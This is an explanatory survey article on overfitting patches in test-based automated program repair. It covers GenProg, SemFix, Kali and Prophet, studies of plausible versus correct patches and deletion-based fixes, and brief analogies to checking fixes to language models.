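# Overfitting patches in automated program repair, and what they imply for fixes to language models

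## How test-based program repair works and what makes a patch correct

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in programs. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a description of what the program should do, and returns a patch, which is a usually small change to the source code. Most software has no complete written description of its intended behaviour, so the tool usually relies on the developers' existing tests instead and changes the code until every test passes.

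This works on almost any program that has tests, which is why the approach became popular. But tests cover only a few of a program's many possible inputs, so a patch can pass every test while leaving the fault in place or breaking something that no test checks. Researchers say such a patch overfits the tests, a term from machine learning, where a model overfits if it reproduces its training examples but does badly on new ones. A similar doubt arises when developers change a language model to stop a bad answer and then check the change on the prompts that produced that answer.

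### Tests and oracles

A test runs all or part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A collection of tests is a test suite. For repair, the suite must contain at least one failing test, which reproduces the fault, and it normally contains passing tests as well. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues explain that the failing tests identify the behaviour to repair and the passing tests represent the behaviour to keep.

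Software engineers call whatever determines the right result the oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues sort oracles by their source. Occasionally there is a formal specification. A tester can also derive the expected result from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. A crash is nearly always wrong, so a tester can count it as a failure without knowing what the program is for. If none of these is available, a person judges the output. In an ordinary test suite, the oracle is an assertion, a line of the test in which a developer has written the expected value.

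Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, which returns a verdict for some runs of the program and none for the rest. This matters for repair because a suite of assertions gives verdicts only on the inputs in the suite, and the tool has no information about which behavior is correct on any other input.

### A repair run in GenProg

GenProg, a tool for repairing C programs, is the standard example. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method, and *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) described it in full. Genetic programming is a form of random search in which the tool keeps a population of candidate programs, copies the better ones, alters the copies and repeats.

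Le Goues and colleagues illustrate test-based repair with a fault in nullhttpd, a small web server. A POST request, which sends data to the server, includes the data's length, and nullhttpd reserved that much memory without checking the number. An attacker could give a negative length, overflow the reserved memory and crash the server or take it over. The failing test sends such a request and checks whether the server is still running. A passing test fetches the home page and compares it with the expected text.

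GenProg localizes the fault by recording which statements each test executes. A statement that only the failing test reaches gets a weight of 1.0. If a passing test also reaches it, the weight drops to 0.01 or 0, depending on the setting. GenProg never alters statements that the failing test does not reach. In the web server, this concentrates the search on the few lines that handle POST requests.

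**Candidate edits.** GenProg picks statements at random according to their weights, and deletes each one, inserts another statement after it or swaps it with another. Every inserted statement is copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably remembered it in another. The assumption holds for nullhttpd, where a different function does check the length. GenProg also combines candidates by joining the first part of one to the second part of another. In the 2012 experiments, each population had 40 candidates and a search ran for at most ten generations per setting.

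**Running the tests.** GenProg compiles each candidate, runs the suite on it and computes a score:

fitness = 1 × (originally passing tests that still pass) + 10 × (originally failing tests that now pass)

A candidate that does not compile scores zero. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to supply the material for the next generation.

The passing tests matter a great deal. Le Goues and colleagues show a variant of the server that survives the attack because it no longer processes any requests. This variant passes the attack test, and only the home-page test rules it out.

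The search ends as soon as one candidate passes every test. By then the candidate has usually collected many irrelevant edits, so GenProg removes edits until removing any one of those left would make a test fail. In the nullhttpd example, only the length check remains, copied into the code for POST requests. Because GenProg uses the same tests for this step as for the search, it would also remove an edit that made a difference only on untested inputs.

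On 16 C programs, 77 per cent of the trials produced a patch, and successful searches averaged about six minutes. A later version stored each candidate as a list of edits instead of a whole program, and tried candidates on a sample of the passing tests before running the full suite. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, used this version and reported repairs for 55 of 105 faults in large open-source programs. A re-examination three years later contradicted that figure.

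### Deriving a patch from the tests

GenProg is a generate-and-validate tool. Such tools produce candidate patches and then run the tests on them. Semantics-based repair (also called synthesis-based) first uses the tests to work out what the new code would have to compute, then constructs code that computes it.

*SemFix* (Nguyen, Qi and colleagues, 2013) demonstrates this on a few lines from an aircraft collision-avoidance program. The function takes an upward separation value for climbing, a downward one for descending, and a switch. When the switch is on, the function should add 100 to the upward value and return 1 if the sum exceeds the downward value, and 0 otherwise. The faulty line uses the downward value instead of the sum, and two of the five tests fail.

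SemFix also starts with fault localization, and ranks statements by how often failing and passing tests execute them. The faulty line comes out on top. SemFix then replaces the expression on that line with an unknown, X, and for each test that reaches the line it works out which values of X would lead to the expected result. Three tests reach it:

| Upward value | Downward value | Expected result | Requirement on X |
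|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | at most 100 |
| 11 | 110 | 1 | more than 110 |
| −20 | 60 | 1 | more than 60 |

A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, now looks for an expression that meets all three requirements. SemFix starts with the simplest expressions. A single constant cannot work, because no number is both at most 100 and more than 110. When the solver can use one addition, it finds "upward value + 100", which is the correct repair.

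The result depends heavily on the test in the top row. Without it, the constant 111 meets both remaining requirements, and since SemFix tries constants first, it would have stopped at a constant before reaching the right expression. A semantics-based patch satisfies the tests by construction, but this doesn't guarantee that it is correct on other inputs.

The approach has the advantage of not assuming, as GenProg does, that the right code already exists somewhere in the program. It scaled poorly at first, but *Angelix* (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, 2016) largely solved this problem by using constraints whose size does not grow with the program, and produced patches for Wireshark, a network analyser with 2.8 million lines of code.

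Language models now write patches directly. In the simplest setup, the prompt contains a buggy program and a statement that it fails at least one of its tests. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this setup to compare models. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sorts 66 repair systems that use language models by whether their designers trained the model further for repair, worked on the prompt, built a fixed sequence of steps around the model, or let the model direct the work itself as a coding agent.

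### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, however the tool produced it. The usual terms for this distinction come from Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), who re-examined GenProg's results in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. A patch is *plausible* if the patched program passes every test used to accept it, and *correct* if it removes the fault and keeps the intended behaviour on all inputs, tested or not. A patch that is plausible but not correct is an *overfitting* patch.

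Whether a patch is plausible depends on the test suite. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that a patch can be plausible under the suite that guided the repair and fail a broader one. Correctness does not depend on the suite, but calling a patch correct is a claim about inputs that nobody has run. The claim concerns the patch's behaviour, so a correct patch need not resemble the one the developers wrote. Wu and colleagues cite a set of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their text from the developers' versions.

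Smith and colleagues made overfitting measurable by giving each program two test suites, one for the tool to use in building a patch and one for evaluating it. Tests that played no part in producing or selecting a patch are *held-out tests*. A patch overfits if it passes the tests it was built with but fails a held-out test, provided the held-out test's oracle is right. A patch that passes every held-out test may still overfit, because those tests are a finite sample too.

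*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) divides the possible inputs into *I*<sub>bug</sub>, those on which the faulty program gives wrong results, and *I*<sub>correct</sub>, all the others. A correct patch fixes the results for every input in *I*<sub>bug</sub> and breaks none in *I*<sub>correct</sub>. A patch can therefore overfit in two ways, by leaving some inputs in *I*<sub>bug</sub> unfixed or by breaking some in *I*<sub>correct</sub>.

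- *Incomplete fixing*: the patch repairs some inputs in *I*<sub>bug</sub> but not all of them. At the extreme it repairs only the single input in the failing test.
- *Regression introduction*: the patch breaks at least one input in *I*<sub>correct</sub>, where the program was right before.

Nothing prevents a patch from doing both.

### A worked example: the stock check

Suppose a shop's program should reject any order larger than the stock. A programmer has written the check like this:

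```
if quantity >= stock:
    reject the order
else:
    accept the order
```

The fault is the comparison, which should be `>`. As written, the code rejects any order for exactly the quantity in stock, such as an order for ten items when there are ten. These orders make up *I*<sub>bug</sub>.

The suite has two tests. An order of 10 from a stock of 10 should go through, and fails. An order of 3 from a stock of 10 should go through, and passes. There is no test with an order larger than the stock. Now take three patches:

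- Delete the check, so that the program accepts every order.
- Make an exception for the tested quantity: `if quantity >= stock and quantity != 10`.
- Correct the comparison: `if quantity > stock`.

With any of the three, the program passes both tests. The table adds three further orders that the suite does not contain.

| Order / stock | Right result | Check deleted | Exception for 10 | Comparison corrected |
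|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 (in the suite) | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 / 10 (in the suite) | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 11 / 10 | reject | **accept** | reject | reject |
| 4 / 4 | accept | accept | **reject** | accept |
| 10 / 4 | reject | **accept** | **accept** | reject |

An order of 11 from a stock of 10 exposes the deletion. The faulty program correctly rejected that order, but the patched program accepts it, so this is regression introduction. It is not also incomplete fixing, because every order equal to the stock now goes through. An order of 4 from a stock of 4 exposes the exception. The patched program still rejects that order, as the faulty one did, so this is incomplete fixing. Neither test catches the other wrong patch.

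The bottom row shows a second defect in the exception, which checks the quantity but not the stock. The shop now accepts an order for ten items when it has only four, an order it rejected before the patch. The patch therefore fixes the bug incompletely and also introduces a regression.

Adding the orders 11 / 10 and 4 / 4 to the suite does not rule out every wrong patch. A fourth patch, `if quantity > 10`, compares the order with a fixed number. It passes both original tests and both new ones, but it is wrong for any shop whose stock is not ten, and it gives the wrong result for the order in the bottom row. Each added test removes some wrong patches, and whether others remain depends on which patches the tool can write.

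Both kinds of tool described above could easily produce the patch that deletes the check. GenProg edits whole statements, not the comparisons inside them, so it can delete the check in one step but can correct the comparison only if the program contains a correct check elsewhere that it can copy. SemFix can rewrite the condition, but because both tests require the condition to be false, it can pass them by using the constant "false", which amounts to deleting the check. A programmer would choose the corrected comparison because they know what a stock check is for, but the two tests contain nothing that favours it over other patches that pass.

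Nobody can list the right result for every input to a real program, so researchers often compare a patch with the *reference patch*, the developers' own fix for the same fault. Much of the evidence comes from Defects4J, a collection of real faults introduced by Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014). It now holds 854 faults from 17 open-source Java projects, each with the developers' fix and at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

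## Patches that pass by deleting functionality

By 2014, researchers had reported repairs by GenProg for 55 of 105 faults, and repairs by two related tools, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair makes the same kinds of edit as GenProg but searches at random instead of evolving better candidates. It reportedly repaired all 24 faults it was tried on, all of which were among GenProg's 55. AE tries single edits systematically and skips any it recognises as equivalent to an earlier one. Its results file listed patches for 54 of the 105 faults.

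All three teams had released their patches, so other researchers could check them. Qi and colleagues did so in 2015, having found no earlier study that systematically examined whether the patches were correct.

### Re-running the accepted patches

Qi and colleagues applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in the original test suite and checked whether the output was correct. For RSRepair, they took only the first five patches for each fault.

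Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 failed even this check, giving wrong output on at least one input from the test suite that was supposed to have validated them. The other 110 were plausible and covered 18 faults, leaving 37 of GenProg's 55 faults without a plausible patch.

Qi and colleagues then studied each plausible patch in the context of its program. Five of the 110 were correct, three for a fault in the Python interpreter and two for a fault in the PHP interpreter. For each patch they judged wrong, they supplied a test that the patched program fails and the developers' version passes, so those verdicts don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

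| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Faults reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Faults with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Faults with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches that amount to a deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |

By these counts, 95 per cent of GenProg's plausible patches overfit, as did 91 per cent of RSRepair's and 89 per cent of AE's.

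### Weak proxies

304 patches passed a test suite while giving wrong output on its inputs, because many of the tests did not check the output. Qi and colleagues call such a test a *weak proxy*, meaning that it checks an easier property that may or may not accompany a correct result.

Each test script for libtiff, a library for reading and writing TIFF images, runs some of the library's tools. Of the 78 scripts, 73 then check only the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it finishes. By convention zero means success, so a tool that writes a garbled image and then returns zero passes such a test. GenProg accepted 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them were implausible.

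The problem with PHP was stranger, because a patch could change the behaviour of the test script as well as the behaviour under test. The program under repair was the PHP interpreter, which is written in C and runs programs written in PHP. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, so running the tests requires a working interpreter. GenProg's test harness, which runs the tests and passes the result to the search, used the patched interpreter for this.

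The harness also checked only the upper eight bits of the script's exit code, and accepted the patch if they were zero. They were zero when all the tests passed, but also when the patch made the script exit with zero despite a failed test. They were zero too when the faulty interpreter crashed and crashed the script too, because the operating system records a crash in the lower bits. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 28 of 44 PHP faults, but only 29 of the PHP patches, covering 5 faults, were plausible. In the conference slides for their paper, Qi and colleagues give an extreme example of a patch the harness would accept, an interpreter whose main program does nothing but exit with code zero.

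RSRepair used the same harness and scripts, and only 5 of its 75 libtiff patches were plausible. AE had a similar problem, with 5 of its 17 libtiff patches and 7 of its 22 PHP patches plausible.

In both programs, the suite contained inputs that could have exposed these patches, but the oracle was too weak to reject the results. Comparing the outputs properly solves that problem, but it would not catch the 105 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every input in the suite and were still wrong.

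### What the plausible patches did

Nearly all of these patches made the failing test pass by deleting functionality, either removing or bypassing the code that the test exercises. Qi and colleagues counted a patch as a deletion if it had the same effect as removing one statement or block, or as inserting one `return` or `exit` so that the code after it never runs. GenProg also inserts and swaps statements, so its patches could look more complicated, but 104 of its 110 plausible patches were equivalent to such a deletion. For 14 of the 18 faults that GenProg patched, all the plausible patches examined were deletions. The same was true for 8 of the 10 faults that RSRepair patched and 22 of the 27 that AE patched.

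Researchers had wondered why GenProg could repair faults with simple patches when the developers had needed complicated ones, but most of the simple patches did not repair the fault. In an earlier experiment, programmers answered maintenance questions about code with GenProg patches as accurately as about code with human-written patches, and with less effort. This is less surprising if most of the GenProg patches had only deleted code.

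According to Qi and colleagues, the deletions commonly occur when only one test exercises a faulty feature. Removing the feature makes the failure disappear, and every other test still passes.

GenProg's fault localization makes this outcome more likely because it steers edits towards statements that only the failing test reaches. Deleting such a statement cannot make a passing test fail, so the deletion only has to satisfy the failing test, which is often easy. If that test fails because the program crashes or rejects a valid input, removing the code responsible can be enough. A deletion is much less likely to work when the test checks the output for a value that the deleted code should have computed.

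Some of the test suites covered very little of the code. *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, 2015) reports coverage for a later and larger version of the benchmark. In the modules that contain the faults, libtiff's 78 tests execute 25 per cent of the statements, and the 12 tests for gzip, a compression program, execute 34 per cent. PHP's 8,471 tests execute 80 per cent, but GenProg and AE still found deletion patches for several PHP faults. High overall coverage is therefore not enough if the tests don't adequately test the feature that contains the fault.

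A weak test suite may be enough for human developers, who would rarely think of removing a feature to make its test pass, but it does not stop a repair tool from doing so.

### What the deletions broke

In one version of libtiff, the fault was in a security check. To read an entry in an image file, libtiff multiplies the number of items by the size of each item and reserves that much memory. If an attacker supplies an enormous count, the product is too large for the variable that holds it and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. To prevent this, the program can divide the product by the item size and see whether the original count comes back. The developers had got the division the wrong way round. In simplified form:

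```
bytes = count * size

faulty check:     if count / size != bytes, reject the image
reference patch:  if bytes / size != count, reject the image
```

For example, an entry with ten items of four bytes each needs 40 bytes. The correct check divides 40 by 4, gets 10 and accepts the image. The faulty check divides 10 by 4, gets 2 in whole-number arithmetic, compares that with 40 and rejects a valid image.

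The test suite included a valid image that the check wrongly rejected, but no image that would cause an overflow. The plausible patches from GenProg and AE removed the check. The patched library accepted the valid image and passed the suite, but it also accepted malicious images. The patches in effect reintroduced CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability in an earlier version of libtiff that lets a remote attacker run arbitrary code. The unpatched program was not open to this attack.

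This is the same mistake as deleting the stock check in the earlier example. In the FreeBASIC compiler, the patches also removed an overly strict check against a buffer overflow, which made the overflow possible.

A malformed archive made gzip run forever. One GenProg patch stopped this but left gzip unable to decompress any non-empty file. For example, an archive containing the letters "AB" came out as unprintable characters. The patch passed because the test suite had no test that decompressed an ordinary file.

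GenProg's other patches for this fault worked only in the test environment. The gzip suite turns on a debugging option that fills newly allocated memory with a non-zero value, and these patches prevented the infinite loop only when that option was on. In normal use the option is off, so the patched gzip still hangs on the same archive.

Some patches removed the code that initializes a variable. The program then uses whatever value is already in memory, so it may pass the tests on one machine and fail them on another.

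Qi and colleagues also re-examined the patches from GenProg's first two papers, in 2009. Of the 11 patches, 9 were wrong and 9 deleted functionality. The only correct ones were for two demonstration programs of fewer than 30 lines. The wrong ones included the patch for nullhttpd, the web server whose missing length check was an example in the previous section. That patch removed the comparison that recognises a POST request instead of adding the length check, so the server answered every POST request with an error. This stops the attack, but a test that only fetches the home page cannot detect the damage.

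### Kali, a tool that can only delete

If the successful patches were nearly all deletions, a tool that did nothing else should do about as well. Qi and colleagues built one and called it Kali. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be involved in the fault, takes the top 500 and tries three kinds of edit, in this order:

- It forces the condition of an `if` statement to be always true or always false, so that the same branch always runs.
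- It inserts a `return` before a statement, so that the rest of the function does not run. If the function has to return a whole number, Kali tries 0 and −1. If it has to return a pointer, Kali returns a null pointer.
- It deletes a statement, along with any statements nested inside it.

The first kind of edit would set the condition in the previous section's stock check to false, producing the patch that accepts every order.

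Kali ran on all 105 faults, with corrected test scripts. It found plausible patches for 27 of them and correct patches for 3, usually within tens of minutes. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2, and AE's counts were the same as Kali's. Kali searched the whole program, whereas GenProg needed a person to name the source file to repair.

Two of Kali's three correct patches were for the same Python and PHP faults that GenProg had repaired, where the developers had also deleted code. For the third, in PHP, Kali made one branch of a condition always run, and the developers had achieved the same effect by rewriting the other branch.

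The comparison of plausible patches is a little unfair to GenProg. Its search stops at the first patch that the harness accepts, so a weak check could end a run that might otherwise have found a plausible patch, whereas Kali had the corrected scripts from the start. This hardly weakens the conclusion that a high count of plausible patches on this benchmark is poor evidence that a tool can construct repairs. Kali cannot write new logic, yet it matched or beat three more elaborate tools.

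Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's patches as hints rather than as repairs, since a deletion that makes the failure disappear often points to the code that needs work.

### The re-run with stronger tests

More tests are the obvious remedy for overfitting, and Qi and colleagues tried this on GenProg. They corrected the PHP harness and changed the 73 weak libtiff scripts to check the resulting image or the data describing it. They also added tests that exposed every plausible but wrong GenProg patch. Then they repeated each GenProg run that had ended in an incorrect patch, using the same random seed.

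GenProg now produced 13 patches for two faults, one in libtiff and one in the web server lighttpd. All 13 were plausible but wrong. Qi and colleagues wrote two more tests to expose them and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

They offer two possible explanations. The first is that GenProg cannot express the correct patches for these faults because it only deletes or copies existing statements. They support this with results from SPR, a newer tool by two of the same researchers. SPR can express correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and GenProg can express only 3 of those patches.

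The second explanation is that the scores give the search little guidance. Most of these faults have a single failing test. The unpatched program already passes all the others, so a candidate can score higher only by passing every test. A candidate that is halfway to a correct repair therefore scores no better than the original program. This fits with the results reported for RSRepair, where random search found patches faster than GenProg and in fewer trials.

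Both explanations could be true, and the re-run does not distinguish between them. It also covered only one tool and the runs that had ended in a wrong patch. Still, it shows that better tests can remove wrong patches, which helps anyone who would otherwise have installed one, but cannot supply a correct patch that GenProg was unable to construct or find.

### When a deletion is the right patch

Deleting code is sometimes correct. The benchmark counts a case as a fault whenever a later version of the program passes a test that an earlier version failed. The developers may have fixed something between the two versions, or they may have changed their minds about what the program should do. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 cases were deliberate changes of functionality, with no fault to repair.

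The Python case was one of them. The old code accepted two-digit years, and it worked as intended until the developers decided to drop the feature. GenProg's patch removed that code. The patch is correct because it gives the behaviour the developers wanted, but it did not fix a fault. Leaving out all 36 cases does not improve GenProg's record, because GenProg has a correct patch for at most one of the 69 faults that remain.

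Researchers classify these cases differently. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues labelled only 12 of the 185 cases in their later benchmark as feature additions, but that benchmark is a different set of cases, and feature additions are only one kind of deliberate change.

A wrong patch can also be useful if it keeps a program running. One version of lighttpd would not start if its configuration file contained an unrecognized setting. The generated patches removed that check, and the server started. Other patches removed code that released memory at the wrong moment. The patched program gradually uses up memory instead of crashing, and it may never run out. Qi and colleagues point out that human developers sometimes remove such code too when a memory fault is hard to fix.

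GenProg's developers argue that deleting functionality may be acceptable when a vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), their retrospective on the project, describes an experiment with a web server that ran a vulnerable version of PHP. GenProg's patch closed the vulnerability but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. The researchers replayed past traffic, including 12,000 requests that used PHP, and compared the responses byte by byte. The share of PHP requests with a different response was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

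They also describe a patch for the directory server openldap that removed a faulty loop for checking large request tags. The patched server can handle only tags up to 127, but openldap defines just 30, so its users wouldn't see a difference.

These examples show that a deletion can be harmless, but the evidence came from outside the test suite. In one case the researchers had a record of real traffic, and in the other they knew which tags the program uses. Past traffic is also unlikely to reveal some kinds of damage. Ordinary users do not send images built to overflow memory, so replaying their requests would probably not have shown that the libtiff patches had reopened a security hole.

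A tool designed to keep programs running doesn't have to delete code. Qi and colleagues contrast GenProg with ClearView, which observes a program during normal use and learns conditions that always hold. If an attack violates one of these conditions, ClearView patches the running program to restore the condition. When hostile testers tried to exploit ten vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, ClearView's patches stopped nine of the ten attacks. At least four of the nine patches were correct, although correctness was not the aim. The patched browser still displayed all 57 ordinary web pages that the testers chose.

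### The response from GenProg's developers

GenProg's developers accepted part of the criticism from Qi and colleagues. On the web page for their newer benchmark, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, Le Goues and her co-authors agree that some of the test suites are inadequate for strong claims about correctness, and call libtiff's "particularly weak". They say they kept the original developers' tests because they did not know enough to define each program's intended behaviour themselves. The GenProg project page, squaresLab's *Experiments*, now marks the 2012 benchmark as deprecated and refers readers to the 2015 release, which "includes important corrections".

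The corrections left some weak proxies in place. When Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the new release no longer accepted patches when the PHP test script crashed. But it still ran the PHP tests with the patched interpreter, and the libtiff scripts still checked only exit codes. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues say they ran the PHP tests this way to stay consistent with how PHP's developers had designed them.

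The retrospective also objects that comparing a patch with the developers' own fix is probably too strict, because there are endless ways to fix a fault. The openldap patch is a good example. But this objection does little to weaken the 2015 counts, because Qi and colleagues had a failing test for each patch they rejected and did not reject any merely for differing from the developers' fix.

In 2017, four of the benchmark's creators published a note on these issues that included results from running the faults with other test harnesses. The benchmark's web page also directs users to the stricter harnesses that Qi and colleagues had written for Kali. Researchers can therefore choose how strictly to check the output, and the number of plausible patches they report depends partly on that choice.

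## How common overfitting is and what drives it

Almost all the patches from GenProg, RSRepair and AE that passed the tests were wrong. How often a tool overfits depends mainly on what fraction of the patches it can write are correct and what fraction of the wrong ones pass the tests.

### The odds for a plausible patch

Suppose a tool can write N different patches for a fault, and K of these candidates are correct. The tests let through a share f of the wrong ones. If the tests' oracles are right, all K correct candidates pass as well, so there are K + f(N − K) plausible patches. The chance that a plausible patch picked at random is correct is therefore

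P(correct) = K / (K + f(N − K))

The same formula applies to a tool that tries its candidates in random order and stops at the first one that passes.

In an invented example, a tool has 1,500 candidate patches, one of them correct, and the tests reject 99 per cent of the wrong ones. About 15 wrong patches still pass, so the correct patch is one of 16 plausible patches, and the chance of picking it at random is about 6 per cent. If the tests let through only 0.1 per cent of the wrong candidates, the chance rises to 40 per cent.

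| Candidates (N) | Correct (K) | Wrong candidates that pass (f) | Chance that a plausible patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 15,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 15,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 25% |

In the third row, the tool has ten times as many candidates but still only one correct patch, which cancels the benefit of the better tests. If K is zero, better tests can only leave the tool with no patch, as happened when Qi and colleagues re-ran GenProg.

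The formula leaves out the order of the search. A tool that tries its most promising candidates first can do much better than a random pick. The value of f depends on both the tool and the tests, because some kinds of wrong patch, such as deletions, pass more easily than others.

### Counting the candidates of two real tools

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) measured these quantities for SPR and Prophet. Both tools generate the same candidate patches, which add a clause to a condition, put a new condition around a statement, replace a variable or constant, or copy in a statement and adapt it. SPR orders the candidates by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model learned from developers' past patches.

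Long and Rinard studied the 69 real faults in GenProg's benchmark, excluding its 36 deliberate changes of functionality. They tried 16 versions of the search space, varying how many statements the tools could edit and how complicated the new conditions and expressions could be. No version contained a correct patch for 45 of the 69 faults. For 15 of the other 24, no version contained more than one correct patch, and the highest number for any fault was four.

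Plausible patches far outnumbered correct ones. In its standard setting, with 12 hours per fault, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for nine faults in programs other than PHP, of which 7 (about 0.3 per cent) were correct. For 13 PHP faults it found 285, of which 18 (about 6 per cent) were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the set. This explanation is reasonable, but PHP is a single program and may differ in other ways.

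Prophet did much better than a random pick. The standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 faults, and for 15 of them the first plausible patch Prophet found was correct, compared with 11 for SPR. Every plausible patch passes the tests, so the improvement over a random pick comes from the ordering of the patches, which uses information about what correct patches usually look like.

### Why a richer search space can yield fewer repairs

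Letting a repair tool write more kinds of patch can reduce the number of correct patches it finds. Long and Rinard's largest search space was 12 to 13 times the size of the standard one and contained correct patches for five more faults, but both tools found fewer correct patches with it. The table covers the faults for which the search space contained a correct patch.

| | Prophet, standard | Prophet, largest | SPR, standard | SPR, largest |
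|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| First plausible patch was correct | 15 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| First plausible patch was wrong | 4 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| No plausible patch within 12 hours | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

So a larger search space does harm because the tool finds wrong plausible patches before the correct one and runs out of time.

Two of the intermediate settings separate these effects. In one, Long and Rinard allowed richer conditions and changed nothing else. The tools found correct patches for no additional faults, but outside PHP the number of plausible patches Prophet found rose from 2,564 to 10,968. Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 11 faults instead of 15, because a wrong patch came first for the other four. SPR's total stayed at 11. In the other setting, the tools could edit 2,000 statements instead of 200. Prophet again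 got 11 faults right, but here it ran out of time on four.

Weak tests also make the time problem worse. A tool can drop a candidate at the first test it fails, but it has to run the whole suite on a wrong candidate that passes every test.

Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios are specific to SPR and Prophet. They expect the same tension when a language model samples many candidate patches, because each extra sample raises the chance of finding a correct patch but also of finding a wrong one that passes the tests.

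Correct patches are similarly scarce for Java programs. Long and Rinard cite an evaluation of three repair methods on 224 faults from Defects4J, in which only 8 of the 42 plausible patches examined were undoubtedly correct.

### Testing patches with a second suite

Long and Rinard had to judge whether each patch was correct. Smith and colleagues avoided that judgement by using held-out tests, which required programs simple enough to have two thorough sets of tests. They used homework from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. Their collection, IntroClass, contains 998 faulty versions of six small programs for tasks such as finding the median of three numbers or counting the syllables in a word. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long.

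Each program has two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, with six to nine tests per program. The other has six to ten tests per program, most of them generated by KLEE, a tool that finds inputs that reach a program's different branches. Smith and colleagues ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand where it missed a branch.

GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) tried to repair the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. Each tool used 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of those tests and made 20 attempts per version at each percentage, with different random seeds, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg produced a plausible patch in 26 per cent of its attempts and RSRepair in 31 per cent.

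Smith and colleagues then used KLEE's tests as held-out tests. The median GenProg patch passed 75 per cent of them, and the mean was 68.7 per cent. RSRepair had the same median and a mean of 72.1 per cent. AE, which they tried more briefly, had a median of 50 per cent.

The 75 per cent is the share of held-out tests that the patches passed, not the share of patches that were correct. A patch that fails even one valid held-out test is wrong. The patches may not account for all of those passes, because a faulty program may pass many of the held-out tests before anyone repairs it.

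### Overfitting in semantics-based repair

Semantics-based tools work out from the tests what the new code must compute, so they might overfit less. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) tested this with SemFix, Angelix, and two variants of Angelix that use a different program, CVC4 or Enumerative, to construct the new expression.

They used 225 faulty IntroClass programs and about 650 from Codeflaws, a collection of faulty programming contest entries. The contest organisers show contestants one set of tests and keep another hidden, so Codeflaws suits the same kind of experiment.

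| Overfitting patches among the plausible ones | IntroClass | Codeflaws |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

These tools usually return the first expression that satisfies the tests, even if many others would. For one program meant to compute a median, Angelix derived its requirements from a single test, with the inputs 6, 2 and 8. Passing that test required two conditions in the program to be false. Angelix's patch made them false but gave the wrong answer for 8, 2 and 6. When Le and colleagues added a test for those inputs, Angelix found a patch that passed all the held-out tests.

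The choice among the remaining expressions also affects whether a patch overfits. For another median program, CVC4 and Enumerative found a correct patch where Angelix's own method did not, because they try variables before constants. Overall, though, both variants overfitted more often than Angelix's own method. Le and colleagues suggest that this is because the variants ignore the original expression and so can replace it with a very different one.

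### Checking patches against formal specifications

A patch can pass all the held-out tests and still be wrong. The IntroClass tasks are simple enough to specify exactly what the result must be for every valid input, and Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) wrote such specifications for *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*. They then used Pex, a code analysis tool, to search for inputs on which a patched program violates its specification. Whenever Pex found one, they ran the original patched program on that input to confirm the failure.

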